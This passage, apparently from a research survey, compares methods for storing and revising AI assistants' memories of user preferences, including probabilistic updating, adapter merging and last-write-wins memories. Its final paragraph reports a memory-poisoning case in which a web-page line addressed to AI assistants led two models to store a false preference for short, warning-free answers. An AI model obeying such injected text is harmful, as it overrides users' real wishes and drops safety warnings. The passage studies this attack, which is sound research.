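HabitusMem does not calculate these probabilities. The equation only explains why it stores each conclusion with its evidence, scope and status (active, superseded or retracted). The name comes from "habitus", the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for lasting dispositions that new experience can reinforce or change.

For each new request, a 9-billion-parameter language model with a LoRA adapter rereads as much of the history as fits and writes only the conclusions relevant to that request. It passes them to a separate agent, which the training leaves unchanged. The system carries no beliefs from one request to the next, so an early mistake in interpreting the user need not persist.

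PersonaMem-v2 is a test of 5,000 questions about users whose preferences may change or who ask the assistant to forget something. Agents with HabitusMem chose the right answer 53.7 per cent of the time when the underlying model was Qwen3.5-397B and 48.4 per cent when it was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 48.9 and 43.8 per cent for the best competing compact memories. Agents given the full history did better, at about 57 and 52 per cent, but used roughly 60 times as much text. When the agents had to write their own answers, they scored higher with HabitusMem (0.33 and 0.38) than with the full history (0.23 and 0.30).

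These gains seem to have little to do with belief revision. One of the four training tasks taught the writer to revise earlier conclusions when new messages arrived. Leaving out that task raised accuracy slightly with Qwen, to 54.4 per cent, and lowered it slightly with DeepSeek, to 47.3 per cent. Hiding the user's current request from the writer lowered accuracy much more, to about 40 per cent with Qwen and 34 per cent with DeepSeek. Most of the benefit thus comes from selecting the conclusions that matter for the question. However, the main training task included some changed and withdrawn preferences, which may already have taught the writer enough about revision.

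*HabitusMem* also reports small tests that varied only the status of a preference. When a newer preference had superseded an old one, each agent answered nine of ten questions correctly. When the user had retracted a preference, the writer recorded the retraction all ten times, but one agent answered only one of the ten questions correctly and the other only two.

The evidence view handles retractions poorly. Someone who says "Please forget that I love modernist architecture" probably still loves it, so the message hardly changes the probability that they do. The user is restricting what the assistant may do with the information. HabitusMem can record that restriction only because it has a status field, since a probability can't represent it.

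### CORE: deciding whether a message counts

*Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) introduced CORE, which represents beliefs about the user's preferences as probabilities. It divides the preferences into slots, such as verbosity, diet and formality, and stores a probability for each value in a slot, including "unknown".

When a message arrives, a trained model gives each value v a score Δ(v) for how strongly the message supports it. From these scores, CORE calculates whether the message is relevant to the slot, how ambiguous it is, and how much it conflicts with the stored belief. It then takes one of three actions. COMMIT lets the message change the stored belief. DEFER leaves the belief unchanged when the message is relevant but unclear, and IGNORE does so when the message is irrelevant or plainly temporary.

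After a COMMIT, a gate g between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the change:

g = σ(w · ψ + c)

Here ψ lists the relevance, 1 minus the ambiguity, 1 minus the conflict, and CORE's confidence in its old belief. The weights w and the constant c come from training, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. After DEFER or IGNORE, g is 0. CORE then chooses the new probabilities p that minimise

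KL(p ‖ old) − g × Σ p(v)Δ(v).

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p has moved from the old probabilities, and the second rewards agreement with the message. The formula is therefore a numerical form of minimal change, and it has a simple solution:

new(v) ∝ old(v) × exp(g × Δ(v)).

If g were 1 and each score were the logarithm of the message's probability given v, this would be Bayes' rule. A smaller g reduces the message's effect. Suppose CORE gives "brief" a probability of 80 per cent and "detailed" 20 per cent, and a new message scores "detailed" 2 points higher. With g = 1, the probability of "brief" falls to 35 per cent. With g = 0.5, it falls only to 60 per cent, so "brief" remains the more probable preference.

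Zhang and colleagues trained CORE on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and compared it with other methods on the same model. On ALOE, a test in which users reveal their preferences gradually, CORE scored 82.9 out of 100 for personalised answers, and the next-best method, RLPA, scored 75.8. They also built a test called PERSIST, which establishes a preference and then introduces vague hints and six kinds of social pressure, such as urgency and appeals to authority. CORE's answers followed the original preference 80.8 per cent of the time, compared with 71.9 per cent for RLPA's.

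A good part of CORE's advantage in resisting unsupported messages comes from its decision whether to commit a change to the stored belief. When Zhang and colleagues removed that step, the share of unsupported messages that changed the belief rose from 11.3 to 22.9 per cent. CORE's advantage is smaller when it should accept what the user says. On ALOE turns with reliable evidence that should change or confirm a preference, CORE ended with the right value 71.7 per cent of the time, against 68.8 per cent for RLPA.

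CORE also departs from Bayes' rule, which affects hesitant users. In Bayesian updating, several weak hints add up to strong evidence. CORE stores nothing from a deferred message, so ten hints can leave the belief unchanged unless the earlier conversation is still available when a clearer one arrives. Because each slot has its own probabilities, CORE also has no direct way to represent the conflict between brevity and tables, and it could accept both requests with high confidence without detecting that they are incompatible.

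### When history outvotes an instruction

Both approaches can overrule a user who has just said plainly what they want, and to that user the assistant is being disobedient, even if it has good reasons. Under the sum rule, someone who has asked for brevity forty times must ask for tables forty-one times before the assistant provides them. Bayes' rule gives the same result if every message is equally reliable and preferences never change.

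Zhang and colleagues tested how CORE responds when a user's preference changes. When a user explicitly announced a lasting change, one message raised the new preference's probability to 58 per cent, making it the most probable value. When the user sounded tentative, the probability stayed at 43 per cent until they confirmed the change. An explicit instruction can therefore override history in CORE, but only if CORE classifies it as explicit and lasting. Zhang and colleagues concede that CORE may be slow to adopt real changes that users express weakly. PERSIST also mostly rewards resistance, even though a user who urgently wants something different can sound much like one of its pressure tactics.

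In Konieczny and Pino Pérez's framework, the assistant can put explicit instructions in the constraint μ, where no number of earlier messages can outvote them, and treat hints, habits and one-off choices as votes. But if two explicit instructions conflict, μ becomes inconsistent, and the assistant again needs a way to choose between them.

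## Storing corrections in the weights: adapter merging and task arithmetic

The approaches described so far store a correction as a sentence or a probability, so someone has to be able to say what the user wants. But a user may rewrite the opening of every draft without being able to explain what was wrong with it. The drafts and rewrites are good training examples, and fine-tuning on them changes how the model writes without anyone stating a rule. The assistant then doesn't consult a list of corrections at run time, so it can't overlook one, and the corrections take up no space in the prompt.

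Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogues that showed a high or low level of one of five personality traits. By scaling the resulting change in weights, they varied the model's agreeableness score from 1.1 to 4.9 on a five-point scale. Adjusting individual neurons varied it only from 3.0 to 4.2.

But when they set all five traits at once, describing the traits in the prompt worked better than merging weights. On a personality questionnaire, the correlation between intended and measured levels was 0.83 with prompts and at most 0.65 with merged weights. For the style of free text, the two methods were about equal, at 0.29 and 0.30. A few adjectives can describe a personality trait, so the case for using weights is stronger for corrections that nobody can put into words.

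### Adding and subtracting task vectors

In 2022 Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues proposed task arithmetic, which combines corrections by adding and subtracting their task vectors. If θ₀ is the original weights and τᵢ is the task vector for correction i, the merged model is

θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢτᵢ.

The coefficient λᵢ sets the strength of correction i. With a single correction and λ = 1, the formula gives back the fine-tuned model.

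Sun and colleagues found that the model became worse at following instructions in general once the coefficients added up to more than 2, so they gave each of the five traits a coefficient of at most 0.4. If the same limit applied to forty corrections weighted equally, each could have a coefficient of at most 0.05.

Repetition also works differently here. If a user asks for brevity twice and the assistant trains the same vector τ each time, the sum contains 2τ. The second request then makes answers even shorter, rather than making a brief answer harder to outvote, as it did when corrections were votes. Sun and colleagues saw this kind of exaggeration when they doubled their vector for low agreeableness and the model went from self-interested to openly abusive.

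Subtracting a task vector, known as negation, is supposed to produce the opposite behaviour. Sun and colleagues tried it on the original model, with these results:

| Trait | Original score | After subtracting the "high" vector | After subtracting the "low" vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
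| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

They write that subtracting a "low" vector raised the trait, but all five scores in the last column are below the original. The model also began to answer with disclaimers about being an AI without feelings. They attribute this to every vector containing general conversational habits as well as its trait, so that subtraction removes both. An assistant therefore can't rely on subtracting "be brief" to get "write at length".

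### Merging two adapters

A low-rank adapter stores the change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. If the original matrix is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the full change has about 16.8 million entries, while an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536.

There are two obvious ways to add two adapters, and they give different results. Adding the products gives B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, which is the sum of the two task vectors. Adding the factors first gives

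(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁.

The last two terms are cross terms, which multiply a factor from one adapter by a factor from the other, and training didn't fit them to any example. Averaging the factors instead of adding them divides all four terms by 4 but doesn't remove the cross terms.

Merging the factors can erase a correction that both adapters make. If B₂ = −B₁ and A₂ = −A₁, the minus signs cancel in the product, so the adapters make the same change to the model, but their factors add up to zero. Separately trained adapters can differ in this way because training determines the product but leaves the factors partly arbitrary. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reduces the problem by rotating each adapter's factors towards a common reference before averaging them. The result still mixes parts of different adapters if they change the model in different directions.

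Adding the products avoids these problems but can take more space. The sum of two rank-8 adapters can have rank 16, and the sum of forty can have rank 320. A designer can store this larger adapter, add it to the model's own weights, or reduce it to a lower rank and lose some of its content.

### TIES and DARE

Adding task vectors often makes the model worse at each task, and two methods from 2023 try to limit the damage. TIES first sets the smallest changes in each vector to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes, takes the sign of the total, and averages only the changes that have that sign. Here it is on two vectors with three weights each, with an overall coefficient of 1:

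| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ₁ | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| τ₂ | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Plain sum | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| TIES without trimming | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| TIES, keeping the two largest changes in each vector | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0 |

At weight 1 the vectors have opposite signs, 0.8 and −0.6. Adding them leaves a change of 0.2, which is small compared with either correction. TIES keeps the 0.8 in full and discards the −0.6 because their total is positive. At weight 2 the vectors have the same sign, so TIES averages them, which prevents the doubling that adding them would cause when a user repeats a request.

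TIES decides the sign of each weight's change separately, and larger changes count for more. If τ₂ had −0.9 at weight 1, the result there would change from 0.8 to −0.9, while the plain sum would only move from 0.2 to −0.1. Suppose τ₁ came from training on one-page reports and τ₂ from training on reports with all the figures. In a model with billions of weights, TIES would favor τ₁ at some weights and τ₂ at others. It doesn't guarantee that the merged model will keep reports to one page or include all the figures. Belief revision would instead keep each correction whole, drop it, or keep something that follows from it.

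DARE sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p, so the average stays the same. With p = 0.5, the result at weight 1 is equally likely to be 0, 1.6, −1.2 or 0.4, depending on which entries are kept. These average 0.2, the plain sum. DARE therefore makes collisions rarer without favouring either side. On the five personality traits, it improved the average questionnaire correlation from 0.58 to 0.65 for task arithmetic and from 0.58 to 0.62 for TIES.

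### Merging directions instead of single weights

Much of the work since 2025 analyzes whole matrices rather than individual weights. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Two updates can conflict in a few important directions even if most of their individual weights agree. *BACAM* (2026) describes one such method, TSV-Merge, which reduces the overlap between the directions that different tasks use. Another method, KnOTS, expresses all the adapters in a shared set of directions before merging them.

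Jeong, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging*, introduced TARA, which gives each direction its own coefficient. The user supplies a weight for each task, and TARA chooses coefficients that make the merged model's predictions more confident, especially on the tasks with the highest weights. They merged eight image-classification adapters and measured how much of each adapter's separate accuracy survived:

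| Method | Average accuracy kept (%) | Accuracy kept on traffic signs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 63.8 | 41.8 |
| TIES | 64.9 | 37.4 |
| DARE with TIES | 63.1 | 37.2 |
| KnOTS with TIES | 68.0 | 48.9 |
| Iso-C, which evens out the strengths of the directions | 73.6 | 73.0 |
| TARA | 76.3 | 42.9 |

TARA has the best average but loses more than half the accuracy on traffic signs, where Iso-C does far better. For an assistant, that would mean following most corrections fairly well and largely ignoring one. The "preferences" in the paper's title are priorities among tasks. They could rank the page limit above the figures, but someone has to supply them, as with the entrenchment ordering in AGM revision.

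Simpler merging methods sometimes work better than more elaborate ones. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) merged instruction-following language models with maths and coding models. The merged models' results mostly fell between those of their two parents, and simpler methods consistently beat more complex ones. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) tested whether adapters combine better if their changes are kept orthogonal (at right angles to each other). When participants compared images from merged adapters, the majority preferred plain merging to orthogonal merging in 81.3 per cent of cases.

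A calculation by Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, helps explain what merging loses. Suppose the training error for one correction is lowest when a certain weight is 0 and rises steeply on either side, while the error for another is lowest at 1 and rises only a ninth as steeply. Averaging the two trained models sets the weight to 0.5, whereas training one model on both sets of examples sets it to (9 × 0 + 1 × 1)/10 = 0.1, because the first error rises faster as the weight moves away from its best value. The two methods give the same result if both errors curve in the same way. Otherwise, merging discards information about how much each correction depends on each weight.

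Zangooei and colleagues tested this on models that judge whether an answer meets a criterion, such as being factually correct. Training on two kinds of examples together scored 90.4 out of 100, training on the main kind alone scored 87.9, and merging separately trained adapters scored 86.6. They constructed the examples to favour joint training, and note that earlier work with unrelated sets of examples found merging better. Joint training also requires keeping the examples behind every old correction and retraining whenever a new correction arrives.

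### Predicting which adapters will survive

A designer would like to know before merging whether a correction will still work afterward. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adapter for each of 824 factual questions that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters got wrong, using the relevant Wikipedia page. The model then answered 639 of the questions correctly. They merged each of these 639 adapters repeatedly with random selections of the others and counted how often the answer stayed correct.

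Corrections survived best when the original model had nearly got the answer right, as measured by the gap in probability between its most probable answer and the correct one. The size of the change in weights hardly predicted survival. The 81 adapters for whole tasks also lost less accuracy in merging if the base model already did the task well. If this carries over to users' corrections, merging will best preserve those close to the model's usual behaviour and will first lose those furthest from it, which users probably have to make most often. Rahamim and colleagues found that adjusting the merging weights for the base model's performance helped the weaker tasks with little harm to the others.

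They also concluded that mergeability depends mainly on the adapter itself, because their most robust adapters merged equally well with any partner. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, disagree. They merged all 190 pairs of 20 image classifiers by five methods and tried to predict the results from 28 measures of how the two models were related. The predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.45 to 0.70, but the most useful measures varied with the merging method, and some had opposite effects under different methods. The most reliable predictor was the similarity of the two tasks' gradients, the directions in which further training would push the weights.

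The two results conflict less than they seem to. Rahamim and colleagues tested partners only for adapters with perfect scores, so the less robust ones may well depend on their partners. Their adapters also taught facts about different subjects, and no two taught different answers to the same question. A correction about page length that survives merging with any number of adapters on unrelated subjects may still fail when merged with one that teaches the model to write longer reports.

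Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, propose using the first 10 per cent of training to predict whether an adapter will merge well, so that a designer can keep a troublesome one separate. They also treat the damage from merging as directional, since a safety adapter may harm a maths adapter more than the reverse. Their results come from a simulator and pilot runs, so the method is still more a proposal than an established result.

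### Interference and contradiction

Nearly all these experiments measure interference, in which training for one task damages performance on another. The tasks are compatible, since a large enough model could recognise both traffic signs and handwritten digits perfectly. If a merged model can't, the merging method is at fault. A better merging method can't resolve a contradiction between two corrections, because no output could satisfy both, as when a board report must fit on one page and include all the figures.

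The vocabulary of the field hides the difference. *CAT Merging* (2025) defines "knowledge conflict" as the increase in error on task k after adding another task's vector Tᵢ to weights Wₖ:

ΔL(k|i) = Lₖ(Wₖ + Tᵢ) − Lₖ(Wₖ).

This number rises both when the second correction disturbs the first by accident and when it contradicts it, so a designer can't use it to decide whether to look for a better method or ask the user. The usual score, the average share of performance kept, doesn't help either. If one correction requires tables in every answer and another forbids them, every answer satisfies exactly one of the two, so a model scores 50 per cent whether it always uses tables, never uses them or chooses at random.

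Interference may also be worse for an assistant than the image experiments suggest. *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* (2025) proposes that interference grows with the overlap between different tasks' inputs, and observes that language tasks overlap more than image tasks. Corrections about the same user's reports overlap almost completely. *BACAM* also points out that methods for combining weights do not directly check whether an agent keeps its behaviour through a long interaction, which is where a user would notice a lost correction.

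### Adapters trained on opposed preferences

Few experiments merge models trained on opposite wishes. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) comes closest. It takes one language model fine-tuned on positive text and another fine-tuned on negative text, and defines blends of the two:

αθ⁺ + (1 − α)θ⁻.

At α = ½ this equals θ₀ + ½(τ⁺ + τ⁻), which keeps the components the two vectors share and cancels those that are exactly opposite.

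Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, measured how close reversing preference labels comes to reversing the change in a model's weights. They trained models on pairs of answers in which people had marked one as more helpful, then trained others on the same pairs with the labels reversed, and did the same for harmlessness. Exactly opposite changes would give a cosine of −1 between the two weight-change vectors. In three models, the cosine was between −0.47 and −0.71.

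Adding two such vectors would therefore not return the model to its starting point. If they are equally long, their sum is √(2 + 2c) times the length of either, where c is the cosine of the angle between them. This factor ranges from 0.76 to 1.03, so the contradictory corrections would leave a change about as large as one of them alone. Liang and colleagues didn't test how a model with that change behaves, because they wanted the difference between the vectors, not the sum.

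Adding θ⁺ − θ⁻ to the base model made it more helpful and more harmless than adding only the vectors from the correctly labelled data. Multiplying the difference by coefficients between −1 and 1 moved both qualities smoothly up and down. Using a negative coefficient probably works better than Sun and colleagues' negation because the subtraction has already removed the habits that both models learned. An assistant could use the same method for length, with one adjustable coefficient instead of separate adapters for brevity and detail. It would still have to resolve the original conflict between the corrections to choose the coefficient.

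Sun and colleagues trained a high and a low version of each of five traits, so they had the vectors needed to test merging contradictory adapters. But their 32 merged models correspond to the 2⁵ ways of choosing one version of each trait, so no model received both. All ten vectors were fairly similar, with pairwise cosines above 0.3. Opposite wishes can produce vectors that point in broadly similar directions, as here, or in broadly opposite ones, as in the work of Liang and colleagues, so the angle between two adapters is a poor guide to whether the corrections behind them contradict each other.

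### Merging for a particular user or request

Researchers have used merging to personalise models, though mostly to make up for a lack of information about the user. *MTA* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) groups users by their histories and trains an adapter for the most active user in each group. For a new user, it blends the adapters of the two most similar of these people, adds the blend to the model, and trains a much smaller adapter on the new user's own data. In tests on people with short histories, its average error in predicting product ratings was 0.20 points, compared with 0.24 for a separate adapter per user and 0.40 for the best method that only retrieved past ratings. It also had the highest accuracy in tagging films, but retrieval did better on a measure that gives rare tags more weight. The blend provides a reasonable first guess about someone who has said little, but the method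 doesn't address what to do when that person's own corrections conflict.

A permanent merge also applies the same compromise to every request, even though the page limit and the figures rule conflict only in reports for the board. *LoRA on the Go* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses adapters for each input. It attaches all 260 adapters for one step, measures how strongly each responds, and blends the outputs of the top 20. On a set of reasoning tests, a Llama model scored 27.3 per cent without adapters and 38.3 or 40.0 with this method, depending on how the response was measured. Choosing adapters by the similarity of their training text and averaging them equally did slightly better, at 42.5.

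Selecting adapters by input could keep the figures adapter out of ordinary reports. But a board report is still a report, so the system would probably select the page-limit adapter for it too and blend the two. The system also has to check its whole collection of adapters at run time, which removes one of the main reasons for storing corrections in weights.

### Corrections that arrive one at a time

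Most merging methods assume that all the adapters are available at once, but a user's corrections arrive over months. In continual merging, updates arrive one at a time and the system cannot go back to earlier ones or to their training data. Shin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Continual Model Merging via Global Singular Subspace Separation*, write step t as

(θₜ merged, sₜ) = M(θₜ₋₁ merged, sₜ₋₁, θₜ new; θ₀).

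At each step, the system combines the previous merged model with the new one and can carry forward a small record, s. Without s, all earlier corrections are a single block of weights, and the system can only weigh the newest correction against the whole block. Early corrections tend to fade, though how much the order matters is a separate question.

Shin and colleagues keep a record of how the last merge distorted the directions of the earlier updates. Before the next merge, their method, GS3R, reverses the distortion, sorts the directions back into groups that probably came from the same task, and gives each task an equal share of the available space. They tested it on 20 image tasks in random orders:

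| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 55.6 |
| Continual TIES | 59.9 |
| Continual task arithmetic | 60.6 |
| GS3R | 72.7 |
| A separate model for each task | 89.8 |

Reversing the distortion alone gave only 61.7 per cent, and sorting the directions alone gave no improvement over doing neither. The losses were much smaller on eight language tasks, where a version of GS3R scored 83.7 per cent and separate models scored 86.4.

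The record plays roughly the same role for merged weights as a plausibility ranking does for a belief set, since two merged models with identical weights can differ after the next merge if their records differ. The record contains only directions and strengths, so it can help preserve an early correction, but it doesn't indicate that the correction was about page length or that the newest one contradicts it.

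## Should the newest correction always win?

In AGM revision, the newest correction always wins, because the success postulate requires the agent to accept whatever sentence it has just received. Many assistant memories follow the same rule without using formal logic. A last-write-wins memory keeps one value for each subject, such as answer length, and overwrites it whenever the user says something new on that subject. Prioritised lists, merging and Bayesian updating all sometimes let an older correction prevail, because it has more authority, because the user has repeated it, or because the new one looks unreliable.

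OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, takes a middle position. It gives OpenAI's rules the most authority, followed by developers' instructions and then users'. Within a level, a later instruction overrides an earlier one that it contradicts. However, a model should not follow an instruction that seems to be a mistake, for instance because the user forgot a "not".

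### What each side assumes about users

The Success postulate respects users' authority over their own wishes and is easy to predict. To predict the result of majority merging, users would need to remember how often they had asked for something else. A mistaken correction should also be easy to fix under Success, since the next correction will win too.

This works only if users mean what they say, say so when they change their minds, and intend each correction to cover the same situations as the one it replaces. The message must also come from the user, and the assistant must record it accurately. In one case from *ProcessPrefBench* (2026), all three models tested stored a related preference about the credibility of data instead of the user's own sentence, so their later answers followed the wrong standard.

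Mistakes can be harder to repair than the argument suggests. *PreferenceScene* (2026) simulated users who gave feedback on computer-designed rooms and misstated a preference in one turn. For preferences misstated in the first turn, the design at turn 2 matched the user's real wishes 29.5 to 59.0 percentage points less often than it did without the mistake. Later feedback reduced the loss to between 10.9 and 20.2 points in the final design, where only one of the four comparisons was statistically clear.

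Opponents of Success also need assumptions: that the assistant knows each correction's authority and scope, that repetition indicates importance, or that the assistant can estimate how often people misspeak and change their minds.

*PreCoMem* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory built on the evidential view. The memory gives each belief a confidence between 0 and 1 and scores how much a new message departs from what it has recalled. A low score strengthens the existing beliefs. A medium score adds a hypothesis with a confidence of 0.5 to 0.7, which becomes a fact if later messages raise its confidence to 0.8. A high score adds the new statement as a fact at 0.85 and lowers the confidence of whatever it contradicts. If a user switches from coffee to tea, the memory can therefore favor tea without deleting the old preference.

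PreCoMem multiplies the score by a measure of how sharply its search singled out particular memories. This makes it cautious when recall is poor, but it can also prevent it from acting on clear corrections. The resulting score must exceed 0.6 before the system corrects anything, and it can never exceed the search measure, so if that measure is 0.5, even the plainest correction becomes only a hypothesis. PreCoMem answered 85.1 per cent of questions correctly on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, against 84.0 per cent for the next-best system. Most of those questions test recall, so the result is weak evidence of how well it handles conflicts.

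Many tests of conflict can't show whether the newest correction should always win, because they assume an answer. *When Context Changes* (2026), for example, uses 1,200 preference dialogues and defines the correct answer as the last value the user explicitly assigned. A model that treated that value as a slip of the tongue and kept an earlier one would lose marks.

### Replacing old entries

The best evidence for removing old entries comes from *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). In its main test, an agent chooses a tool for each of 160 tasks, and a hidden rule decides which tool works. The rule is stable for 40 tasks, drifts slightly for 40, reverses for 40 and then returns. The agent sees what kind of task it has and whether its choice succeeded. The test uses no language model, so the scores depend only on how the memory works.

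An append-only memory keeps every entry in use. The last-write-wins memory stores the latest tool that succeeded for each kind of task. TEPA counts each entry's successes and failures and moves failing entries to an archive, which the agent doesn't search when choosing a tool. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with real data files and ran a public test, MemoryAgentBench. In MemoryAgentBench, the memory receives a stream of stated facts, some of which replace earlier ones, and a language model answers questions about them. The table gives the share of correct results. For the two tool tests, it covers only the full reversal.

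| Memory | Tool choice | Tool choice, real files | Stated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.583 |
| Last-write-wins | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.890 |
| None | 0.309 | 0.298 | not tested |
| TEPA | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.890 |

After the reversal, an agent with an append-only memory did worse than one with no memory. So did the last-write-wins agent, which is surprising because its memory is designed to replace old entries. It failed to replace them because it records only successes. When the stored tool fails, the agent doesn't learn which tool would have worked, so it has nothing to write over the old entry and keeps choosing the same tool.

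In belief revision terms, a failure calls for contraction, which removes a belief without replacing it, but a last-write-wins memory can only revise. When the stream states the new fact outright, revision is enough, and simple replacement does as well as TEPA. Some user corrections, such as "Use tables," supply the new value. Others, such as "No, not like that," only remove the old one, and an assistant that waits for a replacement before dropping it will repeat the mistake.

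TEPA itself does not let the newest observation win. With s successes and f failures, it estimates an entry's reliability as

q = (s + 1)/(s + f + 2),

and archives the entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. An entry with ten successes would need 25 failures to fall that far. A second test therefore matters more: once at least three outcomes are available, TEPA archives an entry whose recent success rate is below 34 per cent. The agent makes most of its errors in the first few tasks after the reversal, before the failures have accumulated. That delay is sensible when a single failure might be bad luck, but not when a user has just given an order.

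The method also depends on recognising when two entries are about the same thing. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20 per cent of the labels identifying each entry's subject, TEPA's score during the reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.777. Like Kumiho, TEPA and last-write-wins memories would miss the conflict in the board report even with correct labels. On questions that require combining several facts, TEPA scored 0.040 and the append-only memory 0.080.

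The result was less favorable in a simulation of changing preferences, where the stored profile was out of date and the user's recent feedback determined the right answer. During the full reversal, the append-only memory scored 0.138, no memory scored 0.837, and a version of TEPA that tries out new entries before relying on them scored 0.872. An outdated profile clearly did harm, but the well-maintained one brought no measurable benefit over the whole simulation, where that version of TEPA and no memory differed by only 0.002.

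### Changes that users never state

A new preference can replace an old one only if the user states it, and people don't always do so. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, give the example of a user who enjoys Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive and from then on prefers direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. Her most recent explicit statement about style is now wrong, so an assistant that follows it will use the wrong style even though it remembers her words perfectly.

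Li and colleagues tested this by generating six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users, averaging about 4,300 turns per user. Life events changed some of the users' preferences, but the conversation that reported an event never stated the new preference. Models then chose among five replies, each suited to a different preference. When a preference had changed, one of the wrong replies suited the old preference.

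If errors were spread evenly, 25 per cent of them would have fallen on the outdated preference. All 25 models in the main test exceeded that figure, averaging 29.2 per cent. The effect was consistent but small: accuracy averaged only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. Most of the difficulty lay in finding the right preference at all. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 per cent of all questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Scores below chance were possible because Li and colleagues had removed every question that any of five models could answer without the history.

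In a smaller test that better isolates the problem, Li and colleagues asked two newer models 200 questions about changed preferences, giving them only the relevant conversations, including the one about the life event. GPT-6 Astra answered 27 per cent correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58 per cent, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. Without that sentence, the models had the evidence they needed but often failed to infer the change from it.

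Success only requires an AGM agent to accept the newest sentence, "I've become chief executive", so it does not cause the problem here. Whether the agent then gave up the Socratic style would depend on its ranking, which could make chief executives who want direct answers more plausible than those who want to debate. A last-write-wins memory would record the promotion under "job" and leave "discussion style" unchanged. Strictly, this case calls for update because the user has changed, rather than the memory having been wrong about her, but update also requires some idea of how preferences follow from circumstances.

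An assistant could also infer too much. Li and colleagues asked 160 people to rate six preferences that a planned experience might affect, before it and again two weeks later. At least two of the ratings moved by three points or more on a seven-point scale after 17.5 per cent of the 470 experiences they analysed, so the old preferences were usually still a good guide. In HorizonBench, by contrast, 59 per cent of the questions about preferences concern ones that had changed. But the events it describes are informative. When three people read a sample of 60, the majority picked the intended new preference in 86.7 per cent of cases.

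### Preferences that don't apply this time

Sometimes a preference is still valid, but the assistant should set it aside. *Cupid* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that people's preferences vary with context, whereas work on personalisation often treats them as fixed. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether models can tell when a preference applies, using 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and user request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one.

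In one pair of situations, a user who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee asks what to buy at a market stall. The user has plenty of credit in the first situation but only enough for the self-serve urn in the second. When Claude Opus 5 had to choose among written replies, it picked the hand-poured coffee in the first situation and the urn coffee in the second. When it wrote its own answer to the second, it told the user to skip the urn and have coffee later at another shop.

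That pattern was general. When choosing among replies, the eight models handled both situations correctly in 23.6 to 66.4 per cent of pairs. When writing their own answers, they did so in only 3.6 to 18.3 per cent, and in 71 to 92 per cent they applied the preference in both situations. The two sets of scores follow different rules, so the size of the drop means little. But the models could often recognise the right answer without producing it. Even on pairs where a model had chosen both replies correctly, its own answers applied the preference both times in at least 71.8 per cent of cases.

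Lu and colleagues also tried telling the models, in a stricter prompt, that a preference can be true without being applicable. When GPT-6 Astra wrote its own answers, its success rate rose from 17.9 to 26.8 per cent, but it still applied the preference in both situations in 54 per cent of pairs. In the multiple-choice version, the stricter prompt made seven of the eight models less likely to use the preference when they should. Checking whether a memory is relevant doesn't help either, since a coffee preference is relevant to any question about coffee. An automatic relevance filter passed the preference in both situations for 98.6 per cent of pairs.

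Neither side of the dispute about Success has a ready answer to this. The message about the wristband's credit isn't a correction, so there is no new preference to accept or refuse. An assistant that overwrote the old preference would serve bad coffee from then on. A prioritised list does better because it can treat the situation as an exception, as it did with the board report, but someone or something still has to notice that the situation conflicts with the preference.

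### Preferences the user never expressed

If the newest correction always wins, anyone who can insert one can also override the user's earlier corrections. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) gave five models 100 everyday questions on which a careless answer could do harm, and varied only what the assistant remembered about the user. In some cases, the model had first summarised a web page containing one line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro then recorded every time that the user wanted very short answers without warnings, although the user had asked only for a two-line summary.

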